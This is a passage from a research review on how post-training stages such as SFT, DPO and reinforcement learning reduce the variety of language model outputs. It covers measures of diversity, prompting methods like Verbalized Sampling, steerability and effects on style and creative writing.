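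Instruct's 38% loss is the net result of two SFT stages. Its own SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and brought variety back up to 62% of the base level. So SFT on broader data increased variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also found that fine-tuning on text from several source models could lessen the loss. Because Instruct's SFT did not start from the base model, the same data would not necessarily cause a 38% loss in a fresh base model.

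Reinforcement learning slightly increased the variety of the Think models' answers on most tasks, but on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it reduced the Instruct models' variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, partly because training changed them less. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a judge model chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time.

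The models lost variety in meaning. The effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. On story prompts, Think's embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, while its n-gram diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise may reflect the base model's weaknesses, since base models often get stuck repeating a sentence, as the Conjecture researchers saw with davinci, and repetition lowers the n-gram score.

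Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might itself have steered them toward one solution. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks (by 32% on geometry problems, for example), but variety did not recover, apart from small gains on stories and on instructions about format. They conclude that the models lost variety because of what they learned.

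All these figures come from one model family at one size. The models were sampled at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. A temperature of 0.6 raises each token's probability to the power 1.67 and rescales the results to sum to 1. This narrows every model's output, but by different amounts, so the percentages could differ at temperature 1.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

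Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that gets a sum wrong in eight different ways counts as diverse, but losing those answers does no harm. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If both distances fall equally, the model has lost real alternatives, but if the distance among correct answers barely changes, training has mostly removed errors.

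On IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required format, 83% of the loss of variety was also present among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% on math problems, and on two programming benchmarks it was 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval). But Think's correct HumanEval solutions looked considerably more uniform when the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of text embeddings.

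On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 attempts right, and its correct answers amounted to 1.7 effective modes. Think and Instruct got about 15 right, and their correct answers on most of the checkable tasks amounted to 1.3 to 1.6 modes. The drop is small, perhaps because correct solutions to a school problem can't differ much, but it still affects majority voting over many attempts. Voting improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by 0.4%, though Think had much less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote.

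This method can't separate errors from alternatives on prompts with no correct answer, and the losses on those prompts were large. Variety in stories fell from 6.9 effective modes to about 2.6. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety. A judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so at least some of the lost stories were probably bad.

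### Evidence from other models

The stage that reduces variety most also differs among other model families. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a separate set of models tested on story writing, SFT caused the largest drop. DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, then caused smaller drops, similar in size to each other.

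*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang et al., 2025) points to SFT as the stage where models lose variety in reasoning. As SFT went on, a model's single attempts improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right soon fell. Later reinforcement learning did not restore it.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers to each. After SFT, the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. Nearly the same requests got the most uniform answers after every stage. The comparison begins after SFT because base models need special prompting to answer requests at all, so it doesn't show how much SFT itself changed the variety of answers.

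In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used ten open models to simulate groups of individuals and compared them with groups of people. In one task, people had picked the color they associated with a word from 88 options, twice for each word, which let the researchers separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. The human group scored 15.82 on their measure of such differences, and every model scored far lower. Versions trained with human or AI feedback were generally at least as uniform as their base or SFT counterparts, except for Gemma models when the researchers used temperature to create the individuals. Since the base and SFT versions also scored far below people on this task, preference training can explain only part of the gap.

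### Does the sameness start in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues go further and argue that the sameness is latent in base models and that later training only brings it out. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they tested: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics. None of these images appeared in the 30 metaphors, so the model could not have copied them from there.

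They then added one metaphor per topic to the SFT data. When it used the image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of the model's later metaphors. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12%. A single example such as "time is a sandwich" had no effect, and about half the metaphors for time still used a river. The model adopted the sandwich image only after training on five to seven copies. At least with a small dataset, SFT therefore amplified existing favorites more easily than it introduced new ones.

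The base models showed the same favorites when the prompt opened like an assistant's reply. Given a plain line such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, it chose a river 87% of the time. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Time was the extreme case. For the other topics, the favorite's share ranged from 16% to 56%.

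These experiments support a weaker claim than the one Fortier and colleagues make. A base model can continue text in many voices, including a helpful assistant's. The assistant's voice turned out to be repetitive, but the plain prompt shows that the model had others. If training makes the repetitive voice the default, users do lose variety, even though the favorite images were already present in the base model. Recent base models were also trained on a good deal of text that resembles assistants' answers, which Fortier and colleagues suggest may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge.

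Formatting has a similar effect in trained models. Chat software wraps each request in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from the same five trained models with and without the template on nine tasks. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story completions, removing the template doubled embedding distance for Llama 3 8B Instruct, from 0.19 to 0.38, and raised it from 0.39 to 0.56 for a Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT but no preference training. Plain labels for the user and the assistant, without special markers, still reduced variety.

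Chat templates complicate any comparison with a base model. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, for instance, the OLMo 2 base model received its prompts as plain text. If the later models get a chat template, part of the drop in variety at SFT comes from the template. The models learned to react to it in training, so the effect is real, but someone who prompts without the template can avoid some of it. Comparisons between an SFT model and its DPO successor don't have this problem as long as both use the same template.

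### Larger models and human data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A judge model labeled eight features of each story, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured variety by how evenly the labels were spread. Variety rose with size among base models, up to 72 billion parameters, but fell with size among the released assistants. The researchers credit NoveltyBench, an earlier benchmark, with the first report of this trend. Asking for several different stories at once made the assistants' stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models'.

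This comparison doesn't show which stage is responsible, but Springer and colleagues also ran SFT on its own. They found that the better a model fitted the training examples, the less varied its stories became. Adding examples reduced variety further. They attribute this to larger models copying a narrow dataset more faithfully. If so, the trend with size can occur without preference optimization, though preference optimization could add to it.

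The same reasoning implies that training a model to copy a varied dataset faithfully should restore variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tested this with answers to social surveys. It measures the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. If people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match half the time. If a model picks one of those options 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

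Three of the four instruction-tuned models tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 or more human answers, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on small datasets could first move a model further from the human level. On one survey, the most human-like model reached 2.22 before recovering. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four toward the human level.

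They also prove that the gap between the model's and people's matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. Imitation doesn't inherently narrow answers, so when SFT narrows them, the training examples are an obvious possible cause.

### The share due to preference optimization

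Preference optimization reduces variety on its own. The summarization experiment of Kirk and colleagues is the cleanest evidence, because the SFT model there had learned from Reddit summaries instead of another assistant's answers, and RLHF still made its summaries much more alike. Preference optimization's share of the total loss varies widely. In Olmo 3, DPO accounts for 4 of the 62 points that the Think line lost (about 6%) and 23 of the 66 that the Instruct line lost (about 35%). DPO accounts for more of the loss than SFT in the larger OLMo 2 model, but SFT removes more variety in most of the other stage-by-stage comparisons.

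Some of the variety lost at SFT may be due to earlier preference optimization of the teacher models. The teachers for Olmo 3 included DeepSeek-R1, whose last training stage used preference rewards, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. A student that imitates their answers can inherit whatever narrowing those rewards caused, which the accounting above attributes to SFT. Inheritance probably doesn't explain the whole loss, since the Llama model in the metaphor experiment settled on images that its added examples never used.

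The DPO figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how much variety a developer would keep by skipping DPO and using the same SFT data. They are a much weaker guide to how varied assistants would be if nobody had ever trained on preferences. Researchers could test this by running SFT twice on the same prompts, once with a teacher's answers from before its preference training and once with its answers from afterward, and comparing the two students.

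## Was the lost variety worth keeping, and can prompting recover it?

Most measures of variety count any difference between answers, whether or not the answers are good, so useless strings of random tokens would score about as high as possible. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. If preference optimization mainly removes bad answers, even a large drop in variety might do users little harm.

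Karouzos and colleagues analyze correct Olmo 3 answers separately, but this addresses the objection only for tasks with right and wrong answers. Shypula and colleagues include a minimum standard in their measure of variety.

### Counting only answers that work

Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the share of a model's samples that are both valid and distinct in meaning. If a model gives K answers to a prompt, the score is

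(number of different meanings among the valid answers) / K

The researchers took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input. One prompt, for example, describes a list of entries with four numbers each and asks for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt, and the researchers ran them all on fixed test inputs. A program was valid if it always returned something and never crashed. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every input, so a program that added the numbers with a loop counted as the same as one that used a built-in function.

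For another 100 prompts, which asked for fiction, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and how much pairs of stories overlapped in theme, because stories can't be tested by running them as programs can. The models tested were Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and assistants built from them.

Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on effective semantic diversity, which adjusts for quality, by 0.77 standard deviations for programs and 1.54 for stories. Without that adjustment, SFT models scored higher on both tasks. SFT models also scored higher when the researchers compared only valid programs, among which the preference-trained models produced more duplicates.

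An invented example shows how both results can hold:

| | SFT model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 32 | 32 |
| Programs that run | 10 | 24 |
| Different programs among those | 9 | 12 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 28% | 38% |
| Chance that two running programs differ | 98% | 72% |

Here the SFT model writes one program twice, while the preference-trained model writes one program 13 times and 11 others once each. Despite this repetition, the preference-trained model gives the user three more ideas because many more of its programs run.

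Which row matters depends on how much work it takes to discard bad answers. Someone who can discard crashed programs automatically could draw about 77 samples from the SFT model and also get 24 running programs, probably with more than 12 different ones among them. Someone who has to read every story to find the good ones is better off with the model that produces fewer bad ones.

The standard for programs was low, since a function that always returns zero counts as valid. The comparisons between models also used a pairwise version of the score, whose definition counts a working program and a crashed one as a distinct pair. Under that rule, 32 copies of one working program score 0%, while 16 copies and 16 crashes score 52%. This doesn't clearly favor either kind of model, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

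The score for a pair of stories is their two quality ratings multiplied together, then multiplied by one minus their overlap. Two stories that each have quality 0.4, with an overlap of 0.2, score 0.13. Two that each have quality 0.8, with an overlap of 0.6, score 0.26, twice as much, although they are much more alike. The result for stories therefore depends on how much weight quality is given and on whether GPT-4.1 mini can distinguish a good story from a polished one.

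Shypula and colleagues single out reinforcement learning as especially helpful, but its large advantage on programs probably has more to do with Tülu 3 than with reinforcement learning. That advantage over SFT was 2.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 for DPO, which could be chance. All the reinforcement learning models in that comparison belong to the Tülu 3 family, so they had already been through DPO. They had no clear advantage on programs when compared directly with DPO models.

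Counting valid answers also doesn't show which good answers are missing. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models' answers with people's. They gave five open assistants three tasks: finding new uses for common objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They placed all the answers in an embedding space and counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer lay within a set distance of it. That distance was the median distance from a human answer to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbor.

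On average, 94 to 98% of the model answers were close to some human answer, compared with 90 to 93% of the answers from a second group of people. The models therefore stayed within the normal human range more reliably than people did. But they covered just 35 to 47% of the human answers, while the second group covered about 89%. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased the models' coverage to 50 to 55%, but slightly more of their answers fell outside the human range.

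The models mostly missed answers that were unusual even among people. In the fan fiction, the missed passages were more likely to have fragmentary prose or characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Some of that may be weak writing, but fans presumably enjoy much of it. Yang and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their figures which training stage caused the gap between assistants and people.

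### Many views in one answer

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that on questions of opinion and advice, a trained model's answers might vary less because each one includes views that were previously spread across several answers. Suppose a base model is asked five times whether people should drink coffee every day, and says yes three times and no twice. A trained model says all five times that it depends and gives the reasons on both sides, so each reader sees both cases even though the answers are alike.

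The title's terms come from a framework by Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if its repeated answers vary in the same proportions as views in some population. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. The latter name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.

Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 yes-or-no questions about contested topics and 50 open-ended questions. On the contested questions, the average word overlap between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were about eleven times longer. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model's usually presented both.

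They then asked GPT-4 whether the chat model's answer covered everything in each base answer. When a base answer contained something the chat model's answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate that base answer unhelpful. They conclude that the training removed little of value on these questions.

Prompting alone produced some of the change. When the researchers put three sample questions and answers before the base model's prompt, its answers also became longer, better and more alike. With further hints about content, its closest answers resembled the chat model's nearly as much as the chat model's answers resembled each other. This fits Fortier and colleagues' evidence that a base model can already answer like an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the chat model can still answer in the base model's other ways.

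The argument also applies only to answers that can be combined. One answer can give five reasons to cut down on coffee, but five stories can't be combined into one story, nor five jokes into one joke. Lake and colleagues caution that their models were small and that their tests can't detect viewpoints the base model lacked.

Researchers have since asked people whether such answers represent them. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,208 Americans write down their views on some of 60 contested questions and rate how well answers from eight models represented those views. The participants also voted on one another's statements, and the researchers used these votes to group the participants by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

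By this standard, a single answer covered between 35 and 41% of the viewpoints, depending on the model. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would have covered 17%, so the models did combine views to some extent. The eight models' answers together represented people much better than any single answer, covering 69% of the viewpoints when a viewpoint counted as covered if at least one answer satisfied its group.

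This doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test base models, whose short answers might have done worse. But it shows that mentioning a view isn't enough to satisfy the people who hold it. Adding views indiscriminately wouldn't solve the problem either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can look more pluralistic just by listing more views, including ones that hardly anyone supports.

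*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared model answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered less of that range once the user had revealed a belief. Users who reveal a belief may therefore see less of the other side, even though they most need to see it.

When a reader needs a decision, even a balanced answer has to recommend something. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will, and put each dilemma to each model ten times. On average, the explanations mentioned 86% of the ethical values at stake, with both sides weighted equally. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases.

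The 25 physicians who took the same test disagreed much more, splitting about 18 to 7 in a typical case. The models were at least as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most as on the others. So the models had a good deal of Overton pluralism and almost no distributional pluralism, the combination Lake and colleagues describe.

This isn't obviously a fault. A patient gains nothing from a model that chooses between treatments at random. The harm appears only across many patients, who all hear the same judgment from one model when they could have sought second opinions from physicians with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues found that models differed in their priorities about as much as the physicians did, so a patient could get a real second opinion by asking another model.

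### Asking for several answers at once

If the missing answers are still in the model, a different prompt might bring them out. Zhang and colleagues propose such a prompt, called Verbalized Sampling, as a remedy for the typicality bias they found in raters. For example, the user asks for five coffee jokes at once, each with its probability, and either takes the whole set or picks one at random.

A model that has settled on the "mugged" joke will give it whenever someone asks for one joke. If someone asks for five, the same model will write five different ones, because a list that repeats one joke five times would be very unlikely text. Zhang and colleagues argue that also asking for the probability of each joke recovers more variety, because the most likely reply then describes how common each joke is, which the model learned from its original training text.

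For example, a model asked directly to name a US state said California 95% of the time and Texas most of the rest. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, those probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

The main test used 30 poems, stories or jokes for each of 100 prompts per task, from a range of commercial and open models. The table gives the average embedding distance as a percentage, with the average human rating in brackets. Human judges compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

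| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Verbalized Sampling raised the embedding score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one text at a time. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieved nearly 90% of that gain for jokes and around 60% for poems and stories. But the human judges noticed almost no extra variety in plain lists of stories, so for longer writing the request for probabilities seems to matter more than the embedding scores suggest.

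For short factual answers, asking the model for probabilities may not matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling, which asks for a probability with each answer, with a plain request for all the answers to a question. After 100 answers, Llama 8B had covered 94% of the possible answers with the probabilities and 92% without, but GPT-4o had covered 87% with them and 93% without.

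When models used the basic form of Verbalized Sampling, a judge model scored their writing lower, with a smaller drop for larger models. A variant in which the model first reasons step by step improved the larger models' writing. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That figure comes from one experiment, on poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and to 10.8 after DPO, the latter being 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30 after every training stage.

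The steady 30 is more informative than the percentage. DPO halved the variety of poems that users got by asking directly, but had little effect on the variety they could get by asking for several at once. It seems to have changed which poem the model writes first without removing its ability to write the others. In this model, the new prompt therefore recovered most of the variety lost at the preference stage, but it didn't reverse the drop from 45 to 30, which was already there after SFT. That earlier loss may be smaller than it looks, because some of the base model's extra variety was probably incoherent text.

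A model can also estimate how much people's answers vary even when its own hardly vary. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on psychology experiments. When researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times on the same item, its answers clustered tightly. When they asked it to estimate the distribution of people's responses, its estimate was closer to the real distribution than its ten answers were in the vast majority of experiments. Forecasting people's answers is a different task from giving its own, but the model could not have made these forecasts if training had erased everything except the usual answer.

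The recovered variety is also useful for making training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 math problems each, one at a time or several at once, and trained smaller models on the results. Before this training, the smaller models solved 32.8% of the test problems on average. Training on problems written one at a time lowered that to 30.6%, while plain lists raised it to 34.3% and Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%. The same two models wrote the problems each time, so the extra variety probably explains the improvement.

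### When instructions stop working

Verbalized Sampling lets the model choose which alternatives to offer, but a user may need a particular one. For example, an assistant might suggest a meat dish by default, which does no harm as long as it suggests a vegan dish to a user who says they are vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from in-context steerability, which is the model's ability to take up another perspective when told to.

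They tested whether training that causes the first also damages the second. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable options, one at each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each end of six such scales, they trained a separate copy of a model to always favor the option at that end. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

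After a small part of the SFT run, the models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics left out of training. At first they could still take the other side on request, but with more training they increasingly chose the favored side regardless of instructions. RLHF and DPO had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

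A model might fail this way because it refuses the instruction or because it can't tell which option the instruction calls for. To find out which, Dierking and colleagues described one end of a scale and asked the model which of the two options expressed it. Performance on this recognition test fell along with steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the steering failures.

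They then took the fully trained Llama models, whose scores on both tests were near zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues don't claim to have shown that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one might carry over to the other.

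The word "recognition" also calls for caution, because a model could understand both descriptions and still fail every question. To pass a question, it had to match both descriptions to the right options, so a model that always picked the collectivist option would get the individualist description wrong each time. Some results fit this explanation. When the researchers removed the options and asked for free-form answers, steerability declined later, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words. The quick recovery also suggests that training had suppressed the distinction without erasing it. But free-form steerability did eventually decline too, so a habit of picking certain options can't be the whole explanation.

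### Hidden from whom?

The poem experiment suggests that a prompt can recover most of the variety that DPO suppressed, while models given the one-sided training ignored a direct instruction. The starting model doesn't explain the difference, since GPT-4.1 mini was among the models that became more varied with Verbalized Sampling and also among those that became hard to steer after further training.

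In Dierking and colleagues' standard setup, the same side won every comparison, so the model could do well by always choosing it. Ordinary preference data rarely contains such a simple rule. Raters may favor the "mugged" joke for coffee, but they also reward other kinds of joke on other topics, and no comparison trains the model to reject every joke about a gap year. Tülu 3's preference data covered a wide range of requests, so most alternatives to a model's usual poem were never consistently rejected. Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. It is most relevant where developers push a model consistently in one direction, for instance on a political or moral question.

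The two tests also measure different abilities. Verbalized Sampling scores well if the five answers differ from one another, whichever five they are. A model could produce five very different essays on a policy and still leave out the view a particular user asked for. In steering, only one answer is right. A model could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second, so evidence that prompting restores variety in poems is weak evidence of whether a model can still represent a minority opinion faithfully.

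In both cases much of the variety was still recoverable. Anyone can ask for five poems, but only someone who can retrain the model can run the recognition exercise. A user of the one-sided model cannot tell that an instruction failed because of the model's training. Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the training objective, which would keep a chosen mix of perspectives in the model's default answers.

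Prompting also helps only people who think to do it. Most people who want a joke about coffee ask for one joke, and they get the one the model produces most often. Karouzos and colleagues argue from their Olmo 3 results that fixes applied when a model is in use won't be enough.

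## What happens to style and creative writing?

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved stories, role-play or other fiction. Heavy users dominated these conversations.

### Random numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built from it, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three are versions of Tülu 3, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Meta trained the fourth, Llama-Instruct, with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several sampled answers.

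West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from each. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 7. The assistants leaned toward 7 much more, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's. The SFT model was the least affected. For the 8-billion-parameter models, West and Potts also raised the temperature until each assistant's next-word probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, but the assistants' valid answers were still more uneven.

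When asked for ten numbers at once, the assistants avoided repeats. In a random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10, about three repeat an earlier number, and only about one such list in 650 has no repeats. The base model's lists most often had three repeats, while the assistants' most often had none. People make the same mistake when they try to look random.

Predictability hurt the models' results in two games. In rock-paper-scissors, they played against a program that had access to the probabilities of their next move and always played whatever beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the program searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

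| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the Tülu rows, rock-paper-scissors results dropped 6 points at SFT and another 13 at DPO. Hide-and-seek results dropped 45 points at SFT and another 36 at DPO. The assistants' chat template may account for some of the drop at SFT, but not for the drop at DPO.

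The last test compared poems from the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the fully trained Tülu. Each model supplied five four-line poems on each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones), for a total of 60. People on Prolific, an online research panel, compared pairs of poems on the same subject. In separate contests, they judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. They made 720 comparisons, 60 in each of the 12 contests, but West and Potts don't state how many people took part.

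Base-model poems ranked first for originality in all four contests and for pleasantness in none. The most preferred poem came from the base model in one contest, Llama-Instruct in one and Tülu in two. The assistants' poems were alike. All five coffee poems by one assistant described something "lifting fog", and three opened with "Rich aroma fills the air". The base model's winning coffee poem opened with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine". Across the contests, a poem's preference rank had almost no correlation with its originality rank (−0.08) and a modest one with its pleasantness rank (0.34). A reward model fitted to such preference judgments would learn to favor pleasant poems but learn little about originality.

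This result is limited evidence. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so another set of judges could easily have picked different winners. The base model's typical poem also did worse than a count of winners suggests, with a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Its winning poem about sleep uses "thy" and reads like nineteenth-century verse, so "original" may have meant little more than unlike the other poems in the contest. The contest also left out the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu, so it can't separate the effects of those stages as the games can.

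### Grammar and overused words

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, in which Reinhart and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, 500 words of human writing and had the models write the next 500. The researchers counted 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "she left, smiling at the crowd") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalizations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "reliance", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

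These figures establish that finished assistants have a recognizable style, but not which training stage gave it to them.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback explains the overuse of words such as "delve". They first had the base and assistant versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these were also significantly more frequent than in the human-written originals. So Meta's training after the base stage changed the model's vocabulary. But that training also included supervised fine-tuning, which Juzek and Ward set aside because nobody had shown that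 it causes overuse.

They then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because developers often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person saw pairs of abstracts that matched in content and length, one with many of the assistant's favored words and one with few. After they excluded careless raters, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 judgments favored the version with more of these words.

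Even a preference this slight could matter, since at β = 0.05 the optimal policy would turn an even split into 87% for the favored version. But it isn't clear that the preference exists. The main significance test treats all 4,039 judgments as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, and it gave the same 52.4%. They call this significant, but they tested it against zero rather than 50%. The standard error works out to about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true figure of 50%.

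Raters chose the wordier-sounding version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most. The experiment can't explain "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts with the best-known AI words, which raters might have recognized. Human feedback is still a plausible cause of overused words, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

### Stories at each stage

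Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the preference stage in fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, they followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through every stage of training. They cut off 3,353 human-written short stories partway through, had each version of the model continue them, and compared the continuations with the original text. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and an open website. The table gives the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

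| Measure | Authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the authors' style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first measure is high when a story stays on one thing and then jumps to another, and low when every sentence moves on by about the same amount. The other two use embeddings designed to capture writing style regardless of subject.

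The base model's style varied six times as much as the human authors', probably because much of its writing was erratic, so the drop at SFT may have been an improvement. DPO then cut the variation from near the human level to about half of it. Li and colleagues also compared five continuations of the same opening. Style across the continuations varied 83% as much as the base model's after SFT and about 40% as much after DPO and RLVR. By that measure, the later stages narrowed style more than SFT did. DPO was probably the main cause, since RLVR changed the other style measures very little.

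The trained model also adapted less to the story it was continuing. The human writers' text differed between *The New Yorker* and the two other sources by up to 0.61 on the same scale of distance, while the final model's continuations differed by at most 0.01.

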